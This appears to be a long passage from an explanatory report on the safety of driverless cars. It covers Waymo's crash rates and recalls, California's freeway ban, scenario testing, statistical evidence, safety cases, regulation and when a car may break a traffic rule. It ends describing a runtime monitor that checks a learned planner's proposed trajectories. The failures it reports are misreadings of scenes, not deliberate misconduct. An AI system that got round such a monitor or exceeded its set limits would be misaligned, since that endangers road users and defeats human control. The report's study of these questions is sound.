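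None of this research is fully independent of the companies. Waymo supplied its own mileage to IIHS, and operators write the crash reports. Jang used a language model to identify from the reports which vehicle had hit the other. Data on where the vehicles were damaged indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these, apparently because it relied on how the operators described events. Jang used the damage data for the main results.

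### Tesla, Zoox and operators in China

Waymo is the only operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can't calculate a comparable crash rate for Tesla or Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi company). IIHS counted 10 police-reportable crashes for Zoox, 50 for Cruise (General Motors' former robotaxi company) and 89 for Waymo, including crashes with a safety driver on board. Zoox's lower count may reflect fewer miles. Tesla started its robotaxi service in 2025, after the study period.

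Chinese services such as Baidu's Apollo Go operate mostly outside US reporting rules. An operator's own total of trips or miles is not enough to compare its cars' safety with that of human drivers. The comparison also requires crash reports that outsiders can check and a benchmark for human drivers in the same Chinese cities.

Jang worked around the lack of mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless cars, across all US operators, with the mix for human drivers. Driverless cars had proportionally fewer single-vehicle crashes and fewer crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that someone hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The ratio was similar without the largest operator, at 14 to 100, but so few crashes remained that the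 true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 45 per 100.

Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars and ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often. The first result is evidence against abrupt braking as a general explanation for why driverless cars are hit from behind.

### Five recalls in a year

The recall reports that companies file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) are better evidence than crash rates, which do not show whether a car understood what was happening around it. A recall of a driverless car usually means a software update, and Waymo owns all the cars affected. The table's information on the two November recalls comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic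 Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus was still stopped for children | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for standing water on faster roads, then drove into it | Interim measures |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed in closed freeway construction zones | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 |
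| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | Software update, completed 6 November 2026 |

The simplest case is the flood recall, in which the software could detect the water and slow the car but then let it continue (NHTSA, 2026). The reasons for failure are more revealing in the other recalls, which involve signals that people set up to control traffic.

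### A polite car and a school bus

In the United States, traffic generally has to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped, but according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some then drove on too soon because of a feature meant to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles.

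That feature had caused no such problem before August 2025, when Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified cars waiting beside a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the cars moved to let it through. Police or other authorities issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025, but nobody was hit.

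Making way for a bus is usually considerate, but a stopped school bus is an exception. The cars detected the bus and began to respond correctly, but then prioritized the wrong consideration. The planner in the invented example made a similar mistake when it ignored the officer's signal.

The update does not seem to have solved the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 Waymo cars after more of them passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal.

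### Closed freeway lanes and the California ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active roadworks.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. The cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and they sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second could happen even if a car perceived everything correctly, if its planner scored driving between two cones as safer than staying behind a slow or swerving vehicle.

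Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software and returned to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also expanded remote assistance for cars that entered a zone by mistake.

The same kind of failure happened again in the autumn. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. It drove briefly on the shoulder before the police blocked it.

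*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said it acted because Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too. It says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

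The patrol cars on Interstate 280 are a good test of whether a driverless car can use context. A planner that represents traffic as positions and speeds treats them as slow vehicles with space beside them. A human driver sees police cars spread across the road and understands that nobody is supposed to pass, even though no sign forbids it.

### When the officer disappears from view

The second November recall closely resembles the hypothetical case of the officer beside the van. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions at a junction, but its view of the officer was then temporarily blocked and it was involved in a collision. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car had apparently recognized the signal but no longer acted on it once the officer was out of sight.

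When an officer signals a driver to stop, the driver knows that the instruction still applies if a passing lorry hides the officer. To keep a driverless car waiting, a planner that works from current sensor data also needs to store the instruction and a condition for ending it, such as a new signal from the officer. Engineers can write that rule, and a network with a memory might learn it. Tests that show an officer's gesture in a single image would not reveal a failure to keep waiting.

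Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. A collision had by then exposed the gap.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city. Waymo's software correctly treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation. The power cut produced so many requests at once that replies were slow. Cars stood still at junctions and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

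Waymo said after the power cut that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most of them evidently coped. It planned to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. A person who has passed three dark signals in a row usually works out that the power has failed and expects the fourth to be dark too. The cars that kept requesting confirmation made too little use of that wider context.

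A stationary taxi seldom hurts anyone directly, but it can delay an ambulance or a fire engine.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, have opened inquiries.

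The 14 mph figure comes from a computer model of a human driver in the same situation at the same starting speed. No person was tested in a reconstruction of the scene. The result depends heavily on how quickly the simulated driver responds. If the car and the driver both brake hard, at 8 metres per second squared, slowing to 6 mph instead of 14 takes about two more metres of braking. At 17 mph, a driver covers those two metres in roughly a quarter of a second, which is small compared with how much a model's response time can change with its settings.

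The claim is still plausible, because Waymo's sensors detect a moving child quickly and the software can brake without the delay a human driver has in moving a foot to the pedal.

Waymo's comparison begins when the child appears, so it covers quick reactions but not how the car approached the school. Anticipation may have been the more relevant human skill here. A careful driver might have seen the double-parked vehicle and the parents dropping off children, and slowed to 10 mph in case someone ran out. That driver could not have hit the child at 14 mph. Researchers would have to measure drivers' speeds outside the same school at the same time of day to find out whether people slow down that much.

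### How both records can be true

The filings and press reports describe about 24 closed-freeway incidents in 2026. None caused an injury, and the crash comparison excludes freeways, so they did not affect Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes. If every incident had injured somebody and been included in the comparison, the reduction would still have been 80%.

The result is very different for crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. If each of the 24 incidents had done so, the reduction in these crashes would have fallen from 95% to about 53%. A car driving at freeway speed among road workers could easily kill someone or cause serious injury, so regulators had good reason to act before anyone was hurt.

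Most human crashes happen in familiar situations, where a driverless car's constant monitoring helps most. Waymo's cars improve most on human drivers at junctions and in single-vehicle crashes, where brief inattention or fatigue can do great harm.

Attention probably explains only part of Waymo's reduction in crashes. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) estimated that better perception and avoiding incapacitation would prevent only about a third of crashes, and Waymo's reduction is much larger. If the estimate was roughly right, the cars must also gain from choices about speed, following distance and when to give way. A car can do all of this without understanding unusual situations, such as why a patrol car is driving slowly across three lanes.

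Serious crashes support the same conclusion. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from a period ending in 2025. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a front wheel came off, a problem unrelated to the driving software. Other people cause many of the crashes involving Waymo's cars, and few of those crashes depend on whether the car understood an unusual scene.

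A car that misreads a rare scene also usually avoids a crash. If it misreads a closed lane, for example, the lane may be empty at that moment or the workers may be farther along. Crash statistics therefore omit most of these errors.

### Do people make the same mistakes?

An association of state school-transport directors has estimated, from one-day counts by bus drivers, that people illegally pass school buses roughly 40 million times a year in the United States. At about 3.2 trillion miles of driving a year, that is around 12 times per million miles. Waymo's 12 citations came over seven weeks in which its cars drove about 20 million miles, judging by the fleet's totals for that year in Understanding AI and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That is 0.6 citations per million miles.

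The comparison is unfair, though it looks excellent for Waymo. Bus drivers count every illegal pass they notice, whereas a car is cited only if someone catches it and issues a ticket. City taxis may also meet school buses more or less often than other cars do. Violations should be measured per encounter with a stopped school bus, but neither estimate includes the number of encounters. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before it decided on the recall, but the filing does not give them.

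It is difficult to compare, even roughly, how often driverless cars and human drivers enter closed lanes. A person who drives between the cones, realises the mistake and leaves creates no record unless there is a crash or a police officer nearby, so people may do this more often than anyone knows. Waymo's cars record everything they do, and the company has to report safety defects.

Human drivers and Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses for different reasons. People who do so are often distracted or in a hurry, and most would admit that they should have waited. Waymo's cars stopped, then moved off because their software wrongly calculated that they should proceed, an error that more attention would not have prevented.

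Human drivers' mistakes are also largely independent, since one driver's lapse doesn't make another's more likely. Waymo's cars share their software, so several can make the same error at the same place within hours, as seven did in the Bay Area on 18 May. A good update can correct the whole fleet in days, which no driver education campaign could do. But the school bus and freeway recalls show how hard it is to write that update when the fault lies in how the car interprets a scene, because details such as the placement of cones vary from one closure to the next.

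## How can decisions that no engineer specified be tested, and against what standard?

A collision revealed that Waymo's cars could stop obeying an officer's signal once something hid the officer from view. To find such faults before a car carries passengers, developers have to think of the situation, reproduce it and decide what the car should have done, which is hard when nobody has specified the right decision.

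### Why a complete specification is out of reach

Car engineers traditionally write down what a system must do, build it and test it against the written requirements. This works well for narrow tasks. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the European Commission's 2022 regulation requires a fully automated car to avoid a collision if:

Time to collision > *v*/2β + ρ + τ/2

Here *v* is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, β is its maximum braking (6 metres per second squared for most cars), ρ is the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it needs to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), the threshold is 11.1/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 ≈ 1.18 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. A tester can stage the manoeuvre on a track and determine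 unambiguously whether the car passed.

The same regulation requires the car to "respond appropriately" to law enforcement agents but gives no formula for doing so. Writing one would mean listing every relevant detail of the scene. If testers described the stalled-van scene with ten features, such as the officer's gesture, the light and the gap in oncoming traffic, and allowed five values for each, there would be 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions of it. Five more features would make about 30 billion. A simulator could run a useful sample, but the sample would never include a feature that the testers had left off the list.

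Testers can check for properties that any acceptable response must have, without specifying the exact response. The car must not hit anyone, move forward when an officer's raised arm signals it to stop, or pull out round a van that is only queuing. Within those limits, the planner can choose the path and speed.

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) explains that conventional vehicle rules prescribe a test with a few conditions and define a pass only for those. Newer rules for automated driving set requirements across a range of conditions without limiting the possible test cases, and authorities can retest production vehicles. A manufacturer therefore can't pass by preparing for one published test, although somebody still has to choose which cases to run.

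### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

A car can cause harm even when every part works as designed. For example, its software may misclassify a patrol car as slow traffic although the camera is working perfectly. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448, the 2022 standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise because the design is inadequate for a situation or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways.

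ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous. The examples below are hypothetical.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car waits behind a queuing van, and tests confirm it | The car sometimes passes a queuing van, and engineers are working on a fix |
| **Unknown** | An officer beckons with a clipboard. Nobody has tested this, but the car would cope | A lorry hides the officer and the car drives off. Nobody has thought of testing this |

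The developer tries to reduce both known and unknown unsafe scenarios. Engineers can deal with a known one by changing the software or by keeping the car away from places where it occurs. They have to search for unknown ones using simulation, test drives, accident reports and analysis of what might confuse each sensor. ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but it does not require them to find every unsafe scenario.

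Waymo's hand-signal recall shows how a scenario can move between groups. If the company had not considered a hidden officer, the case was unknown and unsafe until the collision, and then known and unsafe until Waymo updated the cars. It becomes known and safe only when tests show that the update works. The school-bus recall shows why those tests are needed, because most of the later violations happened after the update.

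### Building the test scenarios

The Commission's regulation sorts test scenarios into nominal ones, which arise in normal driving, critical ones, which include very unlikely conditions, and failure scenarios, in which part of the car breaks. Developers can derive them from recorded data or from experts' knowledge of what could go wrong. Recorded data supply realistic detail but cover only events that sensors have captured. Experts can add events that have not been recorded, such as an officer disappearing behind a lorry.

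A scenario usually starts as a description, such as "an officer directs traffic past a stalled van". Engineers choose what can vary, including the officer's distance from the van and the speed of oncoming traffic, and give each quantity a range. They then pick exact values and run the test. Under the regulation, the ranges for critical scenarios should cover foreseeable values, not only those already found in databases.

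A high pass rate in such tests is not a measure of risk on the road. Testers deliberately choose hard scenarios, and some of these are much more common than others. To estimate how often the car will fail, they have to weight each result:

Failures per mile = Σ *f*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is how often the car meets scenario *i* per mile, *p*ᵢ is its chance of failing when it does, and Σ means adding up the results for all the scenarios. To take invented figures, if a lorry hid a signalling officer once in 100,000 miles and the car then failed one time in 50, this scenario alone would cause a failure every 5 million miles. The sum omits every scenario that nobody has identified, so it is probably too low.

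Physical tests on tracks use standard dummies of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that engineers could tune a car to respond to these dummies but not to people who are dressed differently. An officer is even harder to imitate, because the dummy would need a convincing uniform and wave.

Simulation makes it easier to vary the officer. In a conventional simulator, artists and programmers build each object and write rules for how it moves. A learned world model instead trains on recordings to predict what the sensors will pick up next, based on their readings so far and the car's actions. Repeating the prediction produces a continuous scene that responds to the car, which allows closed-loop testing. GAIA-1, an early example that the British developer Wayve presented in 2023, generates driving video from earlier video, text and the car's actions. With such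 a model, a tester could request the van on its side in a pool of milk without anyone having to build the scene by hand.

Objects and people in the scene may behave wrongly even when it looks realistic. The van might slide as though it weighed nothing, or the officer's arm might drift from "stop" to "come forward" without the model representing this as a change. Gaps in the training data are a more serious problem. If a company trains its planner and its world model on the same driving logs, a gesture missing from the logs may be missing from both, and the test will not reveal that the planner can't handle it.

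Developers can check a simulator by recreating real drives and seeing whether the simulated car behaves as the real one did. The European regulation requires an assessment of a simulator's credibility, and UN News reports that the new UN rules also require virtual test tools to meet strict criteria. However, such checks are most reliable for situations that have already occurred, and testers want world models mainly for situations that haven't.

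### How many miles without a death?

Road driving avoids the problem of artificial scenes, but it provides evidence slowly. Suppose a fleet has an unknown death rate of λ per mile. If deaths are independent events at a constant rate, the chance of none in *n* miles is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−λ*n*)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for λ. Since −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, the answer is:

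λ ≈ 3/*n*

If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/*n* per mile. The US rate in 2024 was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show that a fleet's rate is below this, evaluators need *n* = 3/(1.2 × 10⁻⁸), or 250 million miles without a death. Early federal estimates for 2025 were around 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which raises the distance to about 273 million miles.

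A single death makes the task considerably longer.

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 646 million |

A car with half the human death rate can easily fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, so its chance of having none would be e^(−1.5), or 22%. Evaluators would usually need more miles to show that it was safer than human drivers.

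The European regulation suggests a stricter target, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, as one possible criterion for bringing these cars to market. At 30 mph, the US rate is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing that a fleet meets the European figure would take 30 million hours without a death, or about five and a half years for 1,500 cars each driving ten hours a day. If regulators required such a record before approving a car, they would never approve one, because the car could build up the record only after approval.

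The calculation also relies on these assumptions:

- **The deaths are independent.** Cars that share software can make the same mistake on the same day, as Waymo's did in closed freeway lanes, so one fault could cause several deaths.
- **The miles are representative.** Clean miles on dry city streets reveal little about snow or freeways, and the national rate covers all of them.
- **The software stays the same.** After an update, the formula strictly applies to a new car with *n* = 0.

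Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to the required distance, but the company changed its software many times over that distance. Evaluators can still count some of the earlier miles if they have evidence that an update did not change the relevant behaviour, for instance from running both versions on the same scenarios. A change to the map display may have almost no effect. But after the update that caused Waymo's school-bus failures, the earlier miles did not reliably predict how the cars would behave near a bus.

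### How often does something new turn up?

Developers also want to know how much of the road they have yet to encounter. An estimate that Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking gives a surprisingly simple answer:

P(next event is of a new kind) ≈ *N*₁/*N*

*N* is the number of events recorded so far, and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If we remove one event at random from the record, the chance that its kind appears nowhere else is *N*₁/*N*, because that kind must have occurred only once. The next event on the road is in much the same position as the one removed, so the chance that its kind is new is also about *N*₁/*N*.

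Suppose a company has logged 1,000,000 unusual events, and 400 kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next event is of a new kind is 400/1,000,000, or 0.04%. A fleet that meets 10,000 such events a day would meet about four of a new kind each day, and a fleet ten times larger would meet about 40. These figures are invented, but they show how something very unlikely for one car can happen daily across a company's fleet.

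Most new events may be harmless. In the terms of ISO 21448, the estimate measures how often the car meets unknown scenarios but doesn't separate the safe ones from the unsafe ones. If one new event in a thousand led to a dangerous response, four new events a day would produce a dangerous response about every 250 days. Engineers would have to estimate the proportion of dangerous responses separately, for example by testing the car on new events as they arrive, before adding them to its training data.

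The result depends on how the company defines a "kind". If all officers' gestures count as one kind, the clipboard adds nothing new, but if a wave with a clipboard and a wave from a car window count separately, *N*₁ rises. A company could make its road look familiar by using broad categories, so evaluators should settle the categories before they count. The formula also assumes that the car notices unusual events and that future events come from the same mixture as past ones. The second assumption stops being true when the fleet moves to a new city or winter begins.

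A software update affects the log of events less than it affects the death-free record. The log keeps most of its value because people on the road are just as likely to do something odd whichever version a car runs. But a new perception module may notice or classify events differently, and a new planner may take the car onto different roads. Engineers also can't tell from the log whether the new version can handle a kind of event that the old one handled well, so they have to replay those events.

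### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Neither scenario tests nor road miles are enough alone, so developers combine them in a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision, sets out what a safety case should address. Developers must state their claims, support them with reasons and evidence, look for what might prove them wrong, and keep checking them after the car is on the road. The standard doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe particular road tests.

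Here is how part of a safety case might deal with the claim that a car stays stopped for as long as an officer's signal applies.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the signal | Recordings and track tests with different officers and uniforms | The tests included no officer using a torch at night |
| It keeps waiting when the officer is out of view | Closed-loop simulations in which lorries pass between them | In every simulation, the officer reappears within five seconds |
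| The planner cannot override the instruction | Tests in which moving off would otherwise score better | The instruction is lost when the software restarts |

The last column is the most useful to an assessor because it turns a general worry about the unknown into specific tests, though it still depends on what someone can imagine.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and monitor the component in use. In the officer example, developers would have to show that the data include enough signals, in enough conditions, to support the claim that the car recognizes them. An overall success rate of 99% would not be enough if most of the failures were at night.

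A safety case can also include the evidence about a car's knowledge that Sifakis wants, such as tests of whether a stated reason affects the car's decisions. But its value depends on the people who challenge it, because the company writes the argument, chooses much of the evidence and benefits if the assessor agrees. European approval authorities check the documents through "targeted spot checks and tests", which may be better at finding false statements than scenarios the company left out.

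### The careful and competent driver

Lawmakers have mostly compared a car's driving with good human driving instead of specifying how the car should decide. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles intended to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British law defines careless driving in similar terms, as driving that falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The Act also requires that a car be able to travel legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

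The new UN rules use almost the same comparison. Their January 2026 draft required cars to pose no unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful" person, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules come in two versions. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals, while a global technical regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt.

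| Rules | Standard | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2024 Act | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Passed, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| UN Regulation | At least the level of a competent and careful human driver | Not yet in force |
| UN global technical regulation | The same | Adopted in June 2026, with no direct effect on national law |
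| EU regulation of 2022 | No more risk than manual driving in comparable services and situations | In force, with limits on use and numbers |
| US federal rules | No performance standard specific to automated driving | NHTSA is developing one |

Countries have six months from 30 July to object to the binding UN Regulation, which was adopted on 24 June (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect in late January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave January as the date, but UN News had expected the regulation to enter into force about a month after its adoption.

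EU approval under the 2022 regulation covers automated parking and cars that carry people or goods in a set area or on a set route. Manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) removed that limit in March, but only for automated parking, where the maximum speed is 30 km/h. In January, the European Commission (2026) had told a member of the European Parliament that it was working to remove what it called the biggest remaining barrier.

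In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can demand a recall if a defect appears. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked the public whether the UN template would conflict with existing US safety standards and how it would affect innovation. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, so California could ban Waymo from its freeways.

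The "careful and competent" standard is hard to measure, even if people readily agree on it. The US death rate includes crashes caused by drunk and distracted drivers, so it is too lenient a comparison. If careful drivers had half that rate, evaluators would need 500 million death-free miles, instead of 250 million, to show that driverless cars were as safe. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard, without presuming any method better than another. A British proposal from May 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, mentions methods based on a reference driver and others based on behaviour.

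A reference driver such as ReD suits emergencies, where testers can compare response times and impact speeds. ReD can't represent an officer's wave, so a manufacturer would have to describe what a careful driver does, such as checking the oncoming lane even after the officer beckons, and show that the car does it too. The guidance was due to go to a UN working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

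The EU's AI Act adds little for now. In the published version of the paper on testing, Fernández Llorca (2025) explains that the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply to vehicles only through amendments to the vehicle industry's own rules. It is also unclear which of a car's AI systems count as "safety components", because almost everything that matters for safety in a driverless car is also necessary for the car to work.

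### Who answers for the car's decision?

If the car crosses the solid line and hits a cyclist, the company can't escape responsibility by showing that no engineer chose the manoeuvre. Under the European regulation, the manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its life, even after approval. Britain's Act requires every authorised car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, a person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator also has duties. An injured cyclist would normally claim from the car's insurer, which could then try to recover the money from the company at fault.

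A new EU product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. People who are harmed must show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. Manufacturers generally have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence may matter for unknown unsafe scenarios, but it depends on what anyone could have discovered, so it would probably fail for a company that never thought to test its cars with a hidden officer.

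In the United States, responsibility depends mostly on state law. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer if a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket.

Investigators also need to know what the car did and why. The European regulation requires a car to record the start and end of an "intentional lane crossing", and the reason where appropriate, but the car has to store this record only if something such as a collision or emergency manoeuvre follows within 30 seconds. If the car passes the van successfully, it need not keep a record of crossing the line, so regulators can't count how often cars make such exceptions or how often those exceptions are right. The recorded reason may also differ from what actually caused the decision, as experiments on driving models have found.

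### When may a car break a traffic rule?

Many apparent violations are lawful. For example, a car may cross a solid line when an officer directs it to, or under the British exception for a blocked lane. In these cases the car has followed the law, provided it has interpreted the scene correctly.

Genuine conflicts between traffic rules and safety are rarer. A car might have to cross a solid line to avoid hitting a child when it has no time to stop and the other lane is empty. The European regulation requires compliance with traffic rules and also gives the highest priority to protecting human life. It doesn't set out how to resolve a conflict between the two, but few people would want the car to stay in lane here. The law does prohibit a car from weighing lives by people's personal characteristics or putting its passengers' lives above those of people outside.

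Context doesn't always excuse a violation that seems helpful. Many drivers would edge through a red light to let an ambulance pass, but Britain's Highway Code tells them to make way while obeying traffic signs. A car trained on recordings of considerate drivers might learn to break this rule.

Other violations are only habits. Harvard Law School's *Regulating driverless cars* describes an autonomous car that starts moving from a stop sign before pedestrians have finished crossing, which the article says California law forbids. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, said that driverless cars did not break the law when companies first programmed them, but that a new technology has to follow local norms. "If you stick out like a sore thumb, it will be a miserable experience," he said. He has a point, because a car that drives unlike everyone around it can confuse people. But nothing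 unusual about the scene justifies the violation, and the pedestrians, who bear the extra risk, have no say in it.

In its 2016 policy on self-driving cars, quoted in Streetsblog California's *Will US DOT's Self-Driving Car Rules Make Streets Safe* (2016), the US government recognised that safety, mobility and legality can conflict. It recommended that companies develop their methods for resolving such conflicts openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users.

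One method, proposed by Andrea Censi and colleagues in 2019, is to rank the rules in a "rulebook", where a planner may violate a lower rule only to satisfy a higher one. Suppose the rules, from highest to lowest, are to avoid collisions, obey officers, respect road markings and make progress. If the officer beckons and the oncoming lane is clear, crossing the line violates only the third rule, while waiting violates the second, so the car crosses. Without the officer, waiting violates only the fourth rule, so the car stays behind the van. It could pass only if the rule about markings included the legal exception for blocked lanes. The ranking makes the car's priorities public and testable, but the car must still recognise who is an officer and what the gesture means.

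### Clear rules or room for judgement?

Gleb Tsipursky argues for settling more of these questions in advance. A robotaxi may be safer than people on average and still cause serious problems when an ambulance needs a junction cleared or a construction worker directs traffic, writes Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*. In July 2026, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders, and the US Department of Transportation urged developers to find fixes, as Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports. Tsipursky wants the federal standards now in development to include the following:

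- Manufacturers would identify high-risk conditions in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions, temporary road conditions or the safety of people outside the car.
- They would demonstrate what the car does in each condition, and what happens when its confidence drops.
- Remote staff would have defined powers. Regulators would know which actions staff can authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw that authority.
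- The public would get a plain-language "safety contract" explaining how the cars behave around school buses, blocked lanes, first responders and other predictable exceptions.

Regulators would need evidence that the car recognises when it is outside its "normal playbook", takes a safe default action and lets authorised people intervene. They would not need to read every line of software.

The proposal addresses a weakness in the careful-and-competent standard. If a manufacturer only has to show an overall level of safety, thousands of avoided crashes at junctions could outweigh repeated failures to obey police officers. Separate requirements for responding to officers, school buses and closed lanes would prevent this. Waymo's recalls suggest that these three situations are sensible places to start.

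But a list of predictable exceptions doesn't cover the unpredictable ones, and a default action is safe only in some contexts. Stopping is usually the cautious choice, but a car that stops across the entrance to a fire station creates the problem NHTSA complained about. Tsipursky's plan also depends on the car recognising that a situation is exceptional. Some models in Fail2Drive drove at full speed towards completely blocked roads, so a procedure for unfamiliar situations would not have helped unless something had triggered it.

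These are good reasons to let the car make some decisions that no engineer specified. Probably nobody has written a procedure for a van on its side in a pool of milk, but a learned model may still respond sensibly to it.

The argument for narrow limits on that judgement is that justified exceptions are rare. Suppose a car has to decide whether to break a rule in 100,000 scenes, and breaking it is justified in 100 of them. If the car recognises 99% of the justified cases and misclassifies 1% of the others as justified, it will break the rule correctly 99 times and wrongly 999 times, so about 91% of its violations will be mistakes. To reduce that share to 10%, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

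Regulators could combine the two approaches by fixing who has authority and which outcomes are unacceptable, and leaving the manoeuvre to the planner. An officer's stop signal would hold until the officer or another authorised person released the car. The car could then decide how much room to leave the van, how fast to go and whether to wait for a cyclist. Before breaking a rule with no written exception, the car would need much stronger evidence, such as an imminent collision that it could not avoid lawfully.

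## How can a car be kept within safe limits while it decides for itself?

A planner that chooses its own manoeuvres will stay within fixed limits only if something in the car enforces those limits. Engineers usually add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks each trajectory before the car follows it. The monitor's task is easier than the planner's, because it only has to detect whether a proposed way past a stalled van, for example, is dangerous.

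### A planner and its checker

At the van, the two components would work like this:

1. The learned planner proposes a path through the oncoming lane.
2. The checker compares the path with the positions and speeds of other road users and tests it against its limits, such as a minimum distance from oncoming traffic.
3. If the path passes, the car follows it.
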